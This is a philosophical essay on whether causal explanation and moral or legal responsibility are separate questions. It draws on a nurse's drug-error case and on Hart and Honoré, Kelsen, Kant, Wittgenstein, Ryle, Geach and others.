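# Whether physical explanation and the attribution of responsibility answer different questions about agents

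## The two questions, and what it would mean for them to be separate

We can ask what physically caused a human act, and we can ask who must answer for it. A physical explanation accounts for an event by citing earlier physical states and the laws or mechanisms that connect them to it. Attributing responsibility means holding someone answerable for an act, through blame, praise, punishment or a demand for justification. Some philosophers and legal theorists hold that these questions are separate, so that a person could know every cause of an act and still have to work out whom to hold responsible. This position has no settled name, so we will call it the two-questions view. Critics reply that blame depends on beliefs about what people could have known and done, and that a good causal account can overturn those beliefs. Moral philosophers and lawyers began the dispute, neuroscientists joined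 it, and it now includes the question of who is responsible for what an artificial intelligence does.

### One wrong dose

A hospital cabinet holds two vials of the same drug side by side. Their labels are almost identical, but one solution is ten times as concentrated as the other. A nurse eleven hours into a night shift takes the stronger vial, draws up the usual volume and injects it, and the patient is harmed.

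The physical explanation runs from the light that the label reflects, through the nurse's retina and a tired brain that registers the familiar colours and skips the number, to the muscles that close her hand. Parts of this chain are well studied. Kang, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Associations of Insomnia, Fatigue, and Overtime Work With Self‐Reported Medication Errors* that sleep loss weakens attention, working memory and reaction speed, all of which a nurse needs to check a drug against an order. They surveyed 213 South Korean anaesthesia nurses, and those with fatigue or serious insomnia scored higher on a scale of self-reported errors. Recent overtime made no clear difference, and a single survey cannot establish causes. A randomised trial of hospital interns provides stronger evidence. According to the review *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession*, interns on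 a traditional schedule with extended shifts slept 5.8 hours less a week than interns without such shifts, and made serious medical errors 35.9% more often.

The chain also runs back beyond the nurse, to whoever drew up the rota and whoever designed the label, and nothing in physics determines where an investigator should stop. The psychologist James Reason compared hospital safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident occurring when the holes line up. *It is time to talk about people* describes how he used this model to turn attention from the individual nearest the error to everything else that contributed.

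Another explanation of the injection is that the nurse wanted to relieve the patient's pain and believed the drug in the vial was the usual strength. This is a reason explanation, which explains an act by what the agent wanted, believed or aimed at. It makes the injection intelligible as something she did, without mentioning retinas or muscles. Whether her wants and beliefs are themselves causes is a further dispute.

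Who is responsible for the overdose? The nurse may be, because her job includes reading the number on the vial and she had time to read it. Or the hospital may be, because it stored look-alike vials together and gave her a twelve-hour night shift. These answers appeal to the parties' duties, what each knew, and what it would be fair to expect of them.

A Tennessee court tried a real case of this kind. In December 2017 the nurse RaDonda Vaught overrode an electronic medicine cabinet and gave a 75-year-old patient, Charlene Murphey, the paralysing drug vecuronium instead of a sedative, and Murphey died. Vaught freely admitted several errors, but her admission did not end the trial (Insurance Journal, 2022). Her lawyer argued that she had acted within the norm and that failings at the hospital were at least partly to blame. The jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. An appeal court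 later refused to reinstate her nursing licence (Becker's Hospital Review, *Tennessee court denies RaDonda Vaught’s bid to reinstate nursing license*).

The word "responsible" makes such cases harder to discuss because English speakers apply it to both causes and culprits. In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story, retold in the encyclopedia article *Responsibility*, about a sea captain who lost his ship. The captain insisted that the winter storms were responsible. This is causal responsibility, which a storm can have even though nobody would reproach it. The courts held the captain responsible for negligence and for the loss of life and property. This is legal liability, which depends on how local law treats an act. The narrator adds that the captain is morally responsible for the deaths, meaning that he deserves reproach for them whatever any court decides.

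A person can cause harm without being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that a young child can cause a fire and be too young to blame. Similarly, an adult who sets off an explosion by flipping an ordinary light switch has caused it but had no reason to expect it. Legal liability and moral judgement can also differ. KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error* reports that hundreds of people, many of them nurses, gathered outside the courthouse to support Vaught when she was sentenced. They were probably not disputing which drug she had injected. From here on, "responsibility" without an adjective means moral responsibility.

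### Three strengths of the view

People who say that the two questions are separate may mean claims of very different strength.

The weak claim is that the questions differ in meaning and purpose. A safety investigator who asks why a nurse gave a particular dose wants to prevent the next overdose, and a redesigned label may be a complete answer. A disciplinary panel might ask her the same question in the same words but want a justification, in which case a description of her motor cortex would be irrelevant. The investigator and the panel are playing different "language games", Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for ways of using words together with the activities that give them their point. Similarly, "Slab!" is an order to bring one on a building site, but in a vocabulary lesson it may just be the name of a thing.

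The weak claim is hard to deny, but the word "cause" needs some care. A full physical account includes every relevant condition, whereas people who ask for *the* cause want one condition picked out by some standard. Dray (1986), in *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts*, discusses a famine that a peasant puts down to drought and that officials of a world food authority put down to a government that stored no grain, because the officials expect more of governments. Dray argues that inquirers select causes by the same partly moral standards whether they want to explain a disaster or to attribute responsibility for it. If he is right, "the nurse caused the overdose" may already contain a view about what nurses ought to do, whereas an account of her retina and muscles does not. So strictly physical explanation is more clearly separate from attributing responsibility than everyday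 talk about causes is.

The middle claim is that the fact that an act had causes does not by itself excuse the agent. After all, the correct doses the nurse gave earlier in the night had causes too. The claim matters because of determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. If determinism is true and having causes excuses an act, nobody has ever been to blame for anything. Compatibilism is the view that people can be free or responsible even if determinism is true, and incompatibilism is the view that they cannot.

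Compatibilists have usually defended the middle claim by distinguishing causes from compulsion. In a 1930 argument quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moritz Schlick held that a man is unfree when someone locks him up or forces him at gunpoint to do what he otherwise would not do. No one forced the nurse in this way, and she would have read the number if she had chosen to. On this account, blame requires no more freedom than that. But compulsion can also come from inside. Someone with an overwhelming urge might have acted differently if she had chosen to, yet been unable to make that choice.

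In 1969 Harry Frankfurt imagined a man, Jones, who does something for his own reasons while another man, Black, stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Jones never wavers, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible, which suggests that a condition can make an act unavoidable without bringing it about. Opponents ask how Black can know what Jones is about to do. If earlier events determine what Jones will do, an incompatibilist has no reason to grant that he is responsible, but if they don't, Jones may have had an alternative.

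The best-known objection to the middle claim is the Consequence Argument, which Peter van Inwagen set out in 1983. If determinism is true, the nurse's mistake follows from the laws of nature and events before her birth. Neither was up to her, so, according to the argument, the mistake was not up to her either. This reasoning does not depend on confusing the two questions, because someone can accept that explaining and blaming are different activities and still conclude that no one is ever a proper object of blame. The weak claim therefore does not establish the middle one.

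Much also depends on what answering for an act involves. In *Kant on Free Will*, Pereboom (2025) uses "basic desert" for the idea that a wrongdoer deserves harmful blame or punishment just because she knowingly did wrong, whatever the consequences of punishing her. He contrasts this with moral protest, in which people object to the wrong, ask for an explanation, and aim to reform the wrongdoer, protect others and repair relationships. Moral protest requires a wrongdoer who can respond to reasons, and people can do that even if determinism is true. So the middle claim looks much easier to defend if the nurse's colleagues want her to explain herself and change how she works than if they think she ought to suffer.

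The strong claim is that no causal discovery could ever bear on responsibility. It would protect blame from every advance in science, but it does not follow from the weak claim. Suppose the review finds that the pharmacy mislabeled the vial, or that the nurse had her first epileptic seizure as she pressed the plunger. Either discovery about how the overdose came about would change who should answer for it. Similarly, in football, whether a goal counts is a different question from where the players stood when the ball left the striker's foot, but a referee has to consider where they stood to decide whether the goal counts.

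Hospitals have built this dependence into their procedures. NHS England's *Being fair tool* is a questionnaire for deciding what to do when a safety review raises concerns about one member of staff. Managers may use it only after a review of the wider system has begun, so the two inquiries are distinct. The managers must then establish whether colleagues with similar training would have acted in the same way, whether there were protocols that people could follow, and whether the person was ill or under the influence of drugs or alcohol. If colleagues would have done the same, the managers return to the system rather than the individual, unless they still suspect recklessness, wilful neglect or malice. Nearly every item is about how the error happened. General findings also affect responsibility. Once a hospital knows that extended shifts raise the rate of serious errors, it can foresee those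 errors, and it bears more responsibility when it orders such shifts.

A defender of the strong claim can retreat to the more credible claim that causal findings never settle responsibility without a norm. The finding that any colleague would have made the same mistake excuses the nurse only because people think it unfair to single someone out for what anyone would have done, and no study of fatigue could establish that principle. On Dray's account, Hart and his co-author Tony Honoré similarly held that saying a person caused a harm gives a reason for holding him responsible, though not a sufficient one. The strong claim rules out even an insufficient reason of this kind.

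### The inner decider

Both sides of the dispute often assume that a person contains an inner decider, a part that makes her choices and is distinct from her bodily and mental workings. Ordinary talk encourages this assumption. People say that tiredness got the better of the nurse, or that her hand went to the wrong vial before she could stop it, as though she were separate from her tiredness and her hand. On this view, her guilt depends on whether the decider was in charge or was overpowered.

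Sceptics about free will sometimes assume that decisions require an inner decider, then argue that there isn't one. They trace the process behind the injection from the nurse's retina to her muscles, find no point at which anything else intervenes, and infer that she never decided anything. This follows only if deciding had to be done by something outside the process. One can say instead that glancing at the label, taking it for the familiar one and reaching out was her deciding, and that she did it badly. An inner decider would also need some way of reaching its own decisions, a regress that Gilbert Ryle pressed in the 1940s. Rejecting the inner decider does not refute every sceptic, however. The Consequence Argument doesn't depend on one, but only on the past, the laws of nature and the claim that neither is up to us.

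Immanuel Kant held an early version of the two-questions view, but he also accepted something close to an inner decider. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), he argued that a rational being can consider itself from two standpoints: as part of the world of the senses, it falls under the laws of nature, and as an intelligence, it falls under laws that come from reason alone. His *Critique of Pure Reason* applies the idea to a malicious lie. We may trace the lie to a bad upbringing, bad company and a shameless temperament, believe that these determined it, and still blame the liar. This resembles the middle claim, but Kant thought the claim needed more support than a difference of standpoint. If there were nothing more to our actions than natural causes, he wrote in 1788, our freedom would be no better than that of a turnspit, a roasting device that turns by itself once wound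 up. He therefore held that blame requires a self that begins the act without being determined by earlier causes, and he conceded that we can never know we have one. Pereboom objects that if the free self and the natural self are one, the same being both is and is not determined by earlier conditions; if they are two, it is hard to believe that the free one always happens to choose what the laws of nature were going to produce anyway. Many later writers have wanted Kant's two standpoints without his second self. P. F. Strawson, for example, contrasted resenting a person with managing one in 1962, a difference in how people deal with each other and not in what they are made of.

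## Legal theory from 1950 to 1960: causation and imputation

The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen (1881–1973) borrowed a good deal from Kant but tried to do without Kant's undetermined self. In his 1950 essay *Causality and Imputation* and the 1960 second edition of his *Pure Theory of Law*, he argued that the law has its own way of connecting events, which he called imputation. Causation connects a theft with its causes and effects, while imputation connects it with the punishment that ought to follow.

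### Theft and imprisonment

Relac (2021) explains in *Kelsen's Doctrine of Imputation* that Kelsen's favourite example of a causal law was that metal expands when heated. This has the form "if A is, B is". The law of theft has the form "if A is, B ought to be": if someone steals, he ought to go to prison. "Ought" here means only that a rule joins the two events. It does not imply that prison is morally right for thieves, and Kelsen used the word for what a legal authority permits as well as for what it commands.

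The rule also concerns someone other than the thief. Kelsen notes in *General Theory of Law and State* that morality requires only that people not kill, whereas the law provides that if one man commits murder, another man, designated by the legal order, shall use coercion against him. The law of theft likewise specifies what an official ought to do after a theft, though the official might fail to do it.

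People make legal rules by an act of will and can repeal them in the same way, so, as Relac points out, a breach does not show that a rule is invalid. If a metal bar failed to expand in a furnace, physicists would have to revise their law, but a bicycle thief's escape gives nobody a reason to revise the law of theft. Each escape is, however, evidence for or against a criminologist's estimate that one bicycle thief in fifty goes to prison. Kelsen similarly distinguished the statement that A legally owes B $1,000 from the statement that A will probably pay.

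Thefts often help cause imprisonment, since victims call the police and witnesses give evidence. Kelsen accepted that psychologists and sociologists could study the law in this way. He denied only that they could replace lawyers, because the legal connection between theft and prison holds whether or not the police make an arrest.

Kelsen also held that causal chains are endless in both directions, whereas imputation has only two terms, the conduct and the sanction, and stops at the person who did the deed. The thief stole because he was in debt, he was in debt because he had lost his job, and the causes continue back past his birth. His imprisonment will have effects of its own. Kelsen's view suggests that a norm determines where an inquiry into the overdose should stop, and that nothing in the causal chain shows which norm is right. A rule that penalises nurses for not reading labels stops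 the inquiry at the nurse, and a rule that penalises hospitals for storing look-alike drugs together stops it at the hospital.

In the 1950 essay, which Artosi (2025) quotes in *Can (Should) Law Do Without Free Will?*, Kelsen wrote that "Man is free because his behavior is the end point of imputation". He meant that people are free because we impute punishment to what they do, even though causal laws determine their behavior. This reverses the usual view that we may punish a thief because he was free, and that he was free because causes did not determine what he did. For Kelsen, freedom is a status that a norm gives someone, rather like being a debtor, and no discovery about the brain could take it away.

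Freedom in this sense requires very little, though. If a legislature made sneezing a crime, people who sneezed would be free in Kelsen's sense, and anyone who protested that they couldn't help it would be appealing to a different kind of freedom. Kelsen had a partial reply, because he also thought a norm must be capable of influencing what people do.

### Norms as causes

Kelsen made a bolder argument in the 1960 edition. A legal order exists to get people to behave in certain ways, and it succeeds when the idea of a rule becomes a motive. For example, someone tempted by an unlocked bicycle thinks of prison and walks on, and the thought is one of the causes of her walking on. If her will were exempt from causation, the thought could not affect it, and the legal order could not influence her behavior. Since imputation depends on a legal order, Kelsen concluded that it requires the will to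 be causally determined, which is the opposite of what defenders of free will had said.

The conclusion goes further than the argument, because deterrence only requires that the prospect of prison make theft less likely. Artosi makes a related point using the American philosopher Robert Nozick's distinction between having a cause and being causally determined. Suppose a woman finds a wallet and could, in exactly the same situation, either keep it out of greed or hand it in out of honesty. Whichever she does will have a cause, but nothing beforehand settles which she will do. One may doubt that this leaves her in control, since nothing seems to explain why she would act out of honesty rather than greed. But the case is at least coherent, and Kelsen overlooked it because he assumed that every cause falls under a general law by which its effect always follows.

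Artosi's main charge is that Kelsen contradicted himself. Kelsen held that it must be possible to break a norm, and that a rule commanding what everyone knows will happen anyway by a law of nature is as senseless as one commanding the impossible. But if laws of nature settle whether a particular man will steal, the rule against theft seems to demand of him either what he would inevitably do or what he could not do. Kelsen also warned, only three sections after his argument for determinism, that theorists who treat legislation merely as a means of causing behaviour have lost the "ought" altogether. Artosi asks what then keeps imputation distinct from causation.

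Kelsen answered the problem about senseless norms with the example of telling the truth. He argued that no law of nature makes people always tell the truth. Some other law determines whether they tell the truth or lie in each case, perhaps that people do whatever they expect to benefit them more. The norm that one ought to be truthful can affect this calculation, so it has some point. A norm that people ought not to die would have none, because everyone dies and the idea of the norm could never change that. Artosi objects that it is one thing for a norm not to conflict with the laws of nature and another for its effectiveness to depend on conforming to one.

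Kelsen's answer is better than Artosi allows. A norm would be pointless if people would behave the same way without it. Determinism does not imply that they would, because their belief in the norm may be one of the causes of what they do. Similarly, an alarm clock is useful even if causes determine when its owner wakes up, because the alarm can be one of those causes. The worry about the vanishing "ought" also becomes less serious once we distinguish a person's belief in a norm, which is an event with causes and effects, from what the norm requires, which is not an event. Kelsen directed his warning at theorists who recognised only the belief.

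But this supports having norms in general without justifying the punishment of any particular person who breaks one. When the threat of prison has failed to deter a thief, the Consequence Argument raises the question of whether he may be blamed for being undeterred if determinism is true. The fact that the threat deters other people does not answer that question.

Artosi suggests that Kelsen's freedom belongs to the people who make and apply the law. A legislator chooses what to forbid, and a judge chooses among the readings that a statute leaves open, whereas a citizen's interpretation of the same statute binds nobody. If Kelsen meant this, he attributed freedom to the judge instead of the thief. But the judge's ruling has causes, just as the theft does, and Kelsen would need to explain why the causes of the ruling matter less.

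### Punishment whatever the causes

Although Artosi thinks that Kelsen's determinism fails by Kelsen's own standards, he wants to rescue the claim that imputation does not presuppose an undetermined will. To do so, he turns to Nozick's 1981 theory of retribution. Nozick held that a wrongdoer has flouted correct values, and that punishment reconnects him with them by giving them an effect on his life that he cannot ignore. If earlier causes determined that he would flout those values, they explain why he did, but he still flouted them. He is as disconnected from the values as he would be if his act were undetermined, and the need to reconnect him is as great. Nozick therefore argued that we can develop a theory of deserved punishment without first having a theory of free will.

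Nozick allowed that determinism might reduce the degree of flouting, though never to zero. Artosi finds a harsher version in Kelsen, who held that conduct either conforms to a norm or doesn't, and that a legal order could prescribe a sanction for conduct whatever the motives behind it. On this version, even a serial killer with irresistible motives has flouted the values behind the law of murder, because he knows that the law forbids what he does. Artosi offers the theory to show that rejecting free will is as plausible as accepting it. He does not recommend the theory, and he grants that its result offends many people's moral sense.

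The argument shows that a wrong is still a wrong if it has causes. But a sceptic about free will can agree that the killer defied the law and still deny that he deserves to suffer for it. The sceptic rejects Nozick's premise that defiance is enough for desert. Artosi also describes the people whom this theory would punish as not responsible for what they did. So the theory separates punishment from responsibility rather than responsibility from causal explanation.

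Causal findings also remain relevant. Nozick restricts punishment to people who have flouted correct values and can be reconnected with them. A nurse who harms her patient by misreading a label has not flouted any values. Whether she misread the label or wanted the patient dead is a question about what caused the injection.

### Singling out the cause

Applying Kelsen's formula also requires answering a causal question. If someone kills, an official ought to punish him, and to kill someone is to cause a death. A court therefore has to decide whether the accused caused the death before it can impute anything to him. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré studied how courts decide such questions.

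The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that courts in English-speaking countries conventionally ask two questions. The first is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. If it would not have, the act was a "cause in fact". But far too many things count as causes under this test. Henry VIII's obesity, for example, was probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada. So courts also ask whether the act was the "proximate" or legal cause of the harm. In the English case of *Blaue*, a man stabbed a woman who then refused medical treatment on religious grounds, knowing that she would die without it. She would have lived if he had not stabbed her, but one can still ask whether he or her refusal caused her death. Many legal theorists think such questions are really about policy. Hart and Honoré argued that they are often questions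 of fact, and that judges answer them by distinguishing causes from mere conditions, as everyone does outside court.

Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, reconstructs how Hart and Honoré thought people distinguish causes from mere conditions. On their account, a cause must be either a voluntary human act or something abnormal. When an arsonist burns down a house, the fire needs oxygen as well as his match, but oxygen is normally present in a house, so people call the arsonist's act the cause. In a laboratory designed to be free of oxygen, the oxygen might well be the cause of a fire. What counts as abnormal also depends on who is asking. A woman whose husband has a stomach ulcer may blame his indigestion on the parsnips he ate, because the ulcer is normal for him. His doctor may blame the ulcer, because most people can eat parsnips.

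A later event can also prevent an earlier act from counting as a cause of a harm. In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, A throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. As the flames are about to die out, B deliberately pours petrol on them and the forest burns down. B, not A, caused the forest fire. Similarly, if A knocks B to the ground and a tree happens to fall on B at that moment and kill him, A caused the bruises but not the death. However, if a thief steals a car that its owner left unlocked overnight in New York, the owner is still a cause of the loss, because thieves commonly take advantage of such carelessness.

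On these principles, a hospital that stores look-alike vials together remains a cause of the overdose, even though the nurse acted later. She was not trying to exploit the resemblance, and it is no great coincidence that a tired person confused the vials. If a colleague had swapped them in order to kill the patient, the colleague's act would probably have displaced the hospital's carelessness as the cause.

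Hart and Honoré wanted courts to establish causation as a fact and then use it as a ground for holding someone liable. (Hart had suggested in 1949, and later denied, that saying "A hit B" ascribes responsibility to A and does not describe anything.) But their principles make the search for the cause depend on judgements of responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts treat a later actor as breaking the causal chain only if he acted voluntarily, was free from coercion and was a responsible agent, which excludes the insane, the very drunk and the very young. Suppose one person starts a forest fire with a cigarette and another pours petrol on the flames. A court must decide whether the second person was a responsible agent before it can say whether the cigarette caused the forest fire. If the second person was a four-year-old child, the person who threw the cigarette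 may still have caused it.

"Abnormal" is also ambiguous, as it can mean unusual or improper. A twelve-hour night shift may be usual in a hospital and still be more than a hospital ought to demand. People who take "abnormal" to mean unusual will treat the shift as a background condition, whereas people who take it to mean improper may call it a cause. Psychologists have since tested experimentally how far norms influence causal judgements in this way.

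In one case, two campers each leave a small fire that would have gone out by itself, and a hurricane turns both into major blazes. One camper had seen a reliable forecast of the hurricane, and the other did not know it was coming. On Hart and Honoré's principles, the camper who knew caused the destruction and the other did not. Lipton agrees, and adds that her knowledge makes no difference to the physical story of how the fire spread. A physicist could therefore explain both fires in the same way, while a court reached opposite conclusions about whether each camper caused the damage.

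Dray's point about everyday talk of causes therefore applies to courts too. When judges ask what caused the damage, their answer partly depends on what they think of the people involved.

Lipton thinks Hart and Honoré made too much of abnormality, since the sun warms a rock and pneumonia kills an elderly man without anything abnormal happening. He proposes instead that a cause must make the effect significantly more likely and must mark a difference between what happened and some contrasting case. Suppose a driver speeds for a while, slows down, and later hits a lorry at a junction. If he had never sped, he would not have been at the junction at that moment, but speeding earlier did not make a collision there any more likely, so it was not a cause. The requirement of a contrast also explains the disagreement Dray discussed between the peasant and the food officials. Drought explains why there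 was a famine this year and not in other years, while the lack of stored grain explains why there was a famine in India and not in countries that had reserves.

If Lipton is right, people's interests and moral concerns determine which contrast they ask about, but the facts can determine the answer. We might ask why this patient received an overdose when the patient in the next bed did not, or why one hospital has more overdoses than another that stores its vials apart. Neither answer depends on who deserves blame. Lipton also accepts that something can be a cause without anyone being held responsible for it. In one case, a defendant carelessly left a lift shaft open, and a boy posing as the lift operator invited someone to step in. Hart and Honoré took the boy's act to displace the defendant's carelessness as the cause. Lipton replies that the open shaft may still have been a cause of the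 injuries, even if we blame only the boy.

Lipton's theory still relies partly on norms. How likely an effect was depends on what one holds fixed, and he says that people usually hold fixed whatever is normal in the course of events between the supposed cause and its effect, along with anything abnormal that the agent foresaw.

### Responsibility without causing

Faroldi (2014), in *Responsibility Regardless of Causation*, argues that causation is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. An employer may be liable for what an employee did, and an editor-in-chief for what someone else wrote, because of the positions they hold. Residents of an apartment block who share a kitchen may all be liable when it is dirty, whichever of them had agreed to clean it. Faroldi cites Kelsen in support, who held that lawmakers may attach a sanction to the person who caused the harm but need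 not. Kelsen also believed that people first acquired the idea of causation from the idea of imputation, and he saw a trace of this in the Greek word for cause, *aitía*.

These examples show less than Faroldi claims. An employer is liable only if an employee did something harmful, so a court still needs to find out what the employee caused, even though the employer has to pay for it. The examples are also about legal liability. Few people would think an employer deserved reproach for an accident she could not have prevented, so moral responsibility may depend on what a person caused even where legal liability does not.

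Faroldi also argues that judges have to decide how far back to look for causes and how large a contribution must be before it counts, because purely descriptive facts cannot settle either question. If a murderer's parents had never met, the murder would not have happened, but no court is interested in their meeting. Faroldi accuses Hart and Honoré of conflating natural causation with the attribution of responsibility.

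The legal philosopher Michael Moore takes nearly the opposite view, that whether an action caused a harm is a matter of metaphysics, not legal policy. Faroldi replies that Moore holds three claims that cannot all be true: liability requires causation, omissions do not cause anything, and people are sometimes liable for omissions. Moore can avoid the contradiction by basing blame for an omission on the fact that the harm would not have happened if the person had acted. But this is true of far too many people to identify who is to blame. Faroldi illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio. If my gardener had watered my plants, they would not have died, but the same is true of the Queen of England. The gardener differs from the Queen because he had agreed to water them, which a botanist could not discover by examining the dead plants. But the gardener has an excuse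 if the plants died of a fungus that watering would not have stopped, and a botanist could determine whether they did.

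## Reasons, causes and the ascription of actions, 1945 to 1970

The owner of the dead plants might ask the gardener why he did not water them. The gardener gives a cause if he replies that he had passed out in the heat, and a reason if he replies that he expected rain. The owner can tell him that the reason was a bad one. Between 1945 and 1970, philosophers in Britain and the United States disagreed about whether reasons are a kind of cause. Their dispute matters to the two-questions view because people who demand a justification want to hear reasons. If reasons are not causes, then part of what we assess when we blame someone cannot be discovered by investigating causes.

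### Two uses of "why"

Wittgenstein, in the *Blue Book* that he dictated to Cambridge students in 1933 and 1934, blamed the confusion of reasons with causes on the word "why", which people use to ask for either. Suppose a teacher shows a pupil a coloured sample, tells him that the colour is called red, and later orders him to paint a red patch. If someone asks why he painted this colour, the pupil may give a reason by pointing to the sample and saying that his patch matches it. Or he may give a cause by saying that he heard the word "red" while looking at the sample, so that the colour now comes to mind whenever he hears the word.

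We establish reasons and causes in different ways. To say that an action has a certain cause is to offer a hypothesis, which needs support from a number of experiences in which similar actions followed similar conditions. A pupil needs no such experiences to know his own reason for acting. Wittgenstein compared giving a reason to giving the calculation by which one reached a result. A teacher can check the calculation for mistakes, and whether coffee helped the pupil concentrate does not affect the check. Reasons also come to an end. If someone keeps asking "why?" after the pupil has given his last reason, the pupil will be tempted to offer a cause instead, and may come to think that a reason is a cause he can see "from the inside".

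According to *The Chain of Reasons*, a paper on this part of his work, Wittgenstein thought of reasons as considerations that people can put into words and that guide, justify or explain what they do. A nurse can use "The label is the usual colour" as a premise in her reasoning, but an impulse in her optic nerve can't be a premise, even if she would never have reasoned that way without it.

Wittgenstein, however, allowed two ways of giving a reason. The pupil may describe the route he took, such as picking up the sample and copying it. But he may have painted the patch automatically and pointed to the sample only afterwards, in which case he has described a route he could have taken. His answer then shows that the colour was correct but doesn't explain why he chose it. The difference matters little with patches of paint, but suppose a manager rejects an applicant because of his accent and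 afterwards cites a gap in the applicant's employment record. The gap might justify the decision even if it had nothing to do with it. To decide whether to blame the manager, we need to know which consideration moved him, and that seems very much like a question about causes.

### Natural laws and the policeman

Wittgenstein also lectured on free will, but only the notes of one student, Yorick Smythies, survive. Smythies prepared them for a volume that appeared without them in 1978, according to the biographical article *Yorick Smythies (1917–1980)*, and they were not published until 1989. In *Freedom and fatalism in Wittgenstein's “Lectures on Freedom of the Will”*, Carter (2015) accepts 1939 as the most likely date of the lectures, though others have dated them after the war.

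Wittgenstein began by asking whether a decision is unfree if natural laws determine it. He considered whether a complete set of laws would lead us to stop calling a thief responsible, on the ground that he moved as "inevitably as a stone falling". He thought that regularity in people's decisions does not make those decisions any less free, and that anyone who concludes that the thief is not responsible has misunderstood what a law of nature is. The law of gravitation describes how bodies move but doesn't make them move that way. People misunderstand this when they imagine that a deity wrote the laws in a book before anything happened, or that events run along the laws like a train on rails.

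In his 1939 lectures on mathematics, Wittgenstein contrasted being shoved through a door by a policeman with walking up and down a room. He said that we use the expression "he can't do anything else" to distinguish the shoved man from the walker. He was answering the possible objection that if we knew all the laws and could observe all the particles, we would see that the walker could not do anything else either. Carter sums up the challenge to incompatibilists as "compelled as opposed to what?" In his lectures on free will, Wittgenstein applied the same test to excuses such as drunkenness, headaches and tedious conversations. He accepted that people disagree about how far such things excuse, so a drug might be "too much" for one judge and not for another. But he thought it pointless to say that someone could not have chosen otherwise unless we would deny this of some other people.

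This last step is doubtful. The word "mortal" has a clear opposite, yet everyone is mortal. Incompatibilists can similarly explain what it would be to choose freely and then deny that anyone does. Nor does the Consequence Argument depend on laws compelling people. Wittgenstein's view of laws might still help a compatibilist. If a law merely records what happens, the thief's own behaviour is part of what it records, so it is less obvious that the law is entirely independent of him, though few people will believe that a thief can control the law of gravity.

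Wittgenstein considered a harder case, in which a man in the room below shows onlookers that he can make Wittgenstein walk wherever he likes by turning a crank on a machine. Wittgenstein notices nothing and, if asked afterwards, says that he was free. If the machine made him do something wildly out of character, such as killing someone, a court that learned about it would acquit him, whatever he said about feeling free. In a second version, the machine makes him do only what everyone expected, such as quarrelling with someone he quarrels with every day. Unlike Frankfurt's Black, the man operates the machine throughout. On Carter's reading, Wittgenstein presumed that a court would excuse him in this version too.

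He then asked why anyone should compare ordinary cases with such a special one. An incompatibilist can answer that in both cases something the person neither chose nor knew about determines what he does. A compatibilist can reply that the machine, unlike the laws of nature, carries out another man's plans. But it's not clear why this difference should matter so much to the person whose legs are moving.

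Wittgenstein said that he did not want to argue for or against free will. He could even imagine that, if some mechanism displayed the causes of everything we do, we would stop distinguishing between the walker and the man whom the policeman shoves, and he added that he would be very sorry. Carter takes this to show that Wittgenstein was not an ordinary compatibilist, since showing that blame is consistent with natural laws does not defend blaming people. One can also apply Wittgenstein's two uses of "why" here, because a display of the machinery might cause people to stop blaming thieves without giving them a reason to stop.

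### Acts of will

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that we explain nothing about the difference between a man who walks through a door and one whom a policeman shoves through it by saying, as most people would, that the first wills his own movements. Suppose that a man pulls a trigger, and that his act is voluntary because an inner act of will, or volition, causes his finger to move. If the volition is itself voluntary, then on the same account an earlier volition must have caused it, and another must have caused that, so he could never have started. If it is not voluntary, it is hard to see how something that merely came over him could make the shot his fault. Ryle also pointed out that nobody reports how many volitions they performed before lunch, or can say whether they were quick or slow.

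Ryle thought that we settle questions of fault without looking for volitions. If a boy ties a granny knot instead of a reef knot, we ask whether he knew how to tie a reef knot and whether anyone or anything prevented him. If he knew how and nothing stopped him, it was his fault. Similarly, a disciplinary panel can judge whether a nurse was at fault by finding out whether she knew how to read a label and whether someone jogged her elbow, without investigating any inner act of will.

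Defenders of volitions can reply that a volition makes a movement voluntary without being voluntary itself. This stops Ryle's regress, but it also removes the appeal of an inner decider, who was supposed to choose in the same sense we wanted to explain. The regress also applies only to causes that are themselves acts. A thirsty man doesn't have to decide to be thirsty, so his thirst could help cause him to drink without starting a regress. Ryle's argument therefore doesn't rule out that wants and beliefs cause what people do.

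### "He did it"

In *Ascriptivism* (1960), Geach agreed that acts of will are a myth, but objected to what some Oxford philosophers had concluded from this. They held that to call an act voluntary is to ascribe it to someone, meaning to hold him responsible for it, and not to state anything, about its causes or otherwise. Geach called these philosophers ascriptivists, and his main target was H. L. A. Hart's 1949 essay *The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights*.

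Duarte d'Almeida (2016), in *Geach and Ascriptivism*, reconstructs Hart's argument. We see a man strike a woman and say "Smith hit her". Then we learn that he was hammering in a nail when she got in the way, or that she was about to hit him with a hammer, or that a bully forced him to do it, or that he is mad. Hart thought we would then refuse to say "he did it", at least without qualification, even though Smith's hand did strike her. Since our knowledge of the blow has not changed, Hart inferred that "he did it" had ascribed liability based on the facts, rather than merely describing the blow, and that the excuse defeated this ascription.

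Hart took this pattern from the law. A student of contract learns that there must be at least two parties, an offer, an acceptance and "consideration", meaning something each side gives in return. Even when these conditions are met, a court may refuse to enforce a contract that someone signed under a threat. The student does not understand what a contract is until he has also learnt what can follow the word "unless". Hart called such concepts "defeasible", a term property lawyers use for an interest that lasts unless certain events end it.

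If Hart was right, ascribing an act is a different activity from explaining it. Geach reports that ascriptivists took comfort from this, since an ascription could never conflict with a scientific account of how the act came about, a view very close to the strong claim. The excuses Hart himself recognises count against it. One is that Smith was aiming at a nail, which is a claim about how the blow came about. An ascriptivist can say that such facts support or undermine an ascription without ever forcing anyone to make or withdraw it, but this gives up the strong claim.

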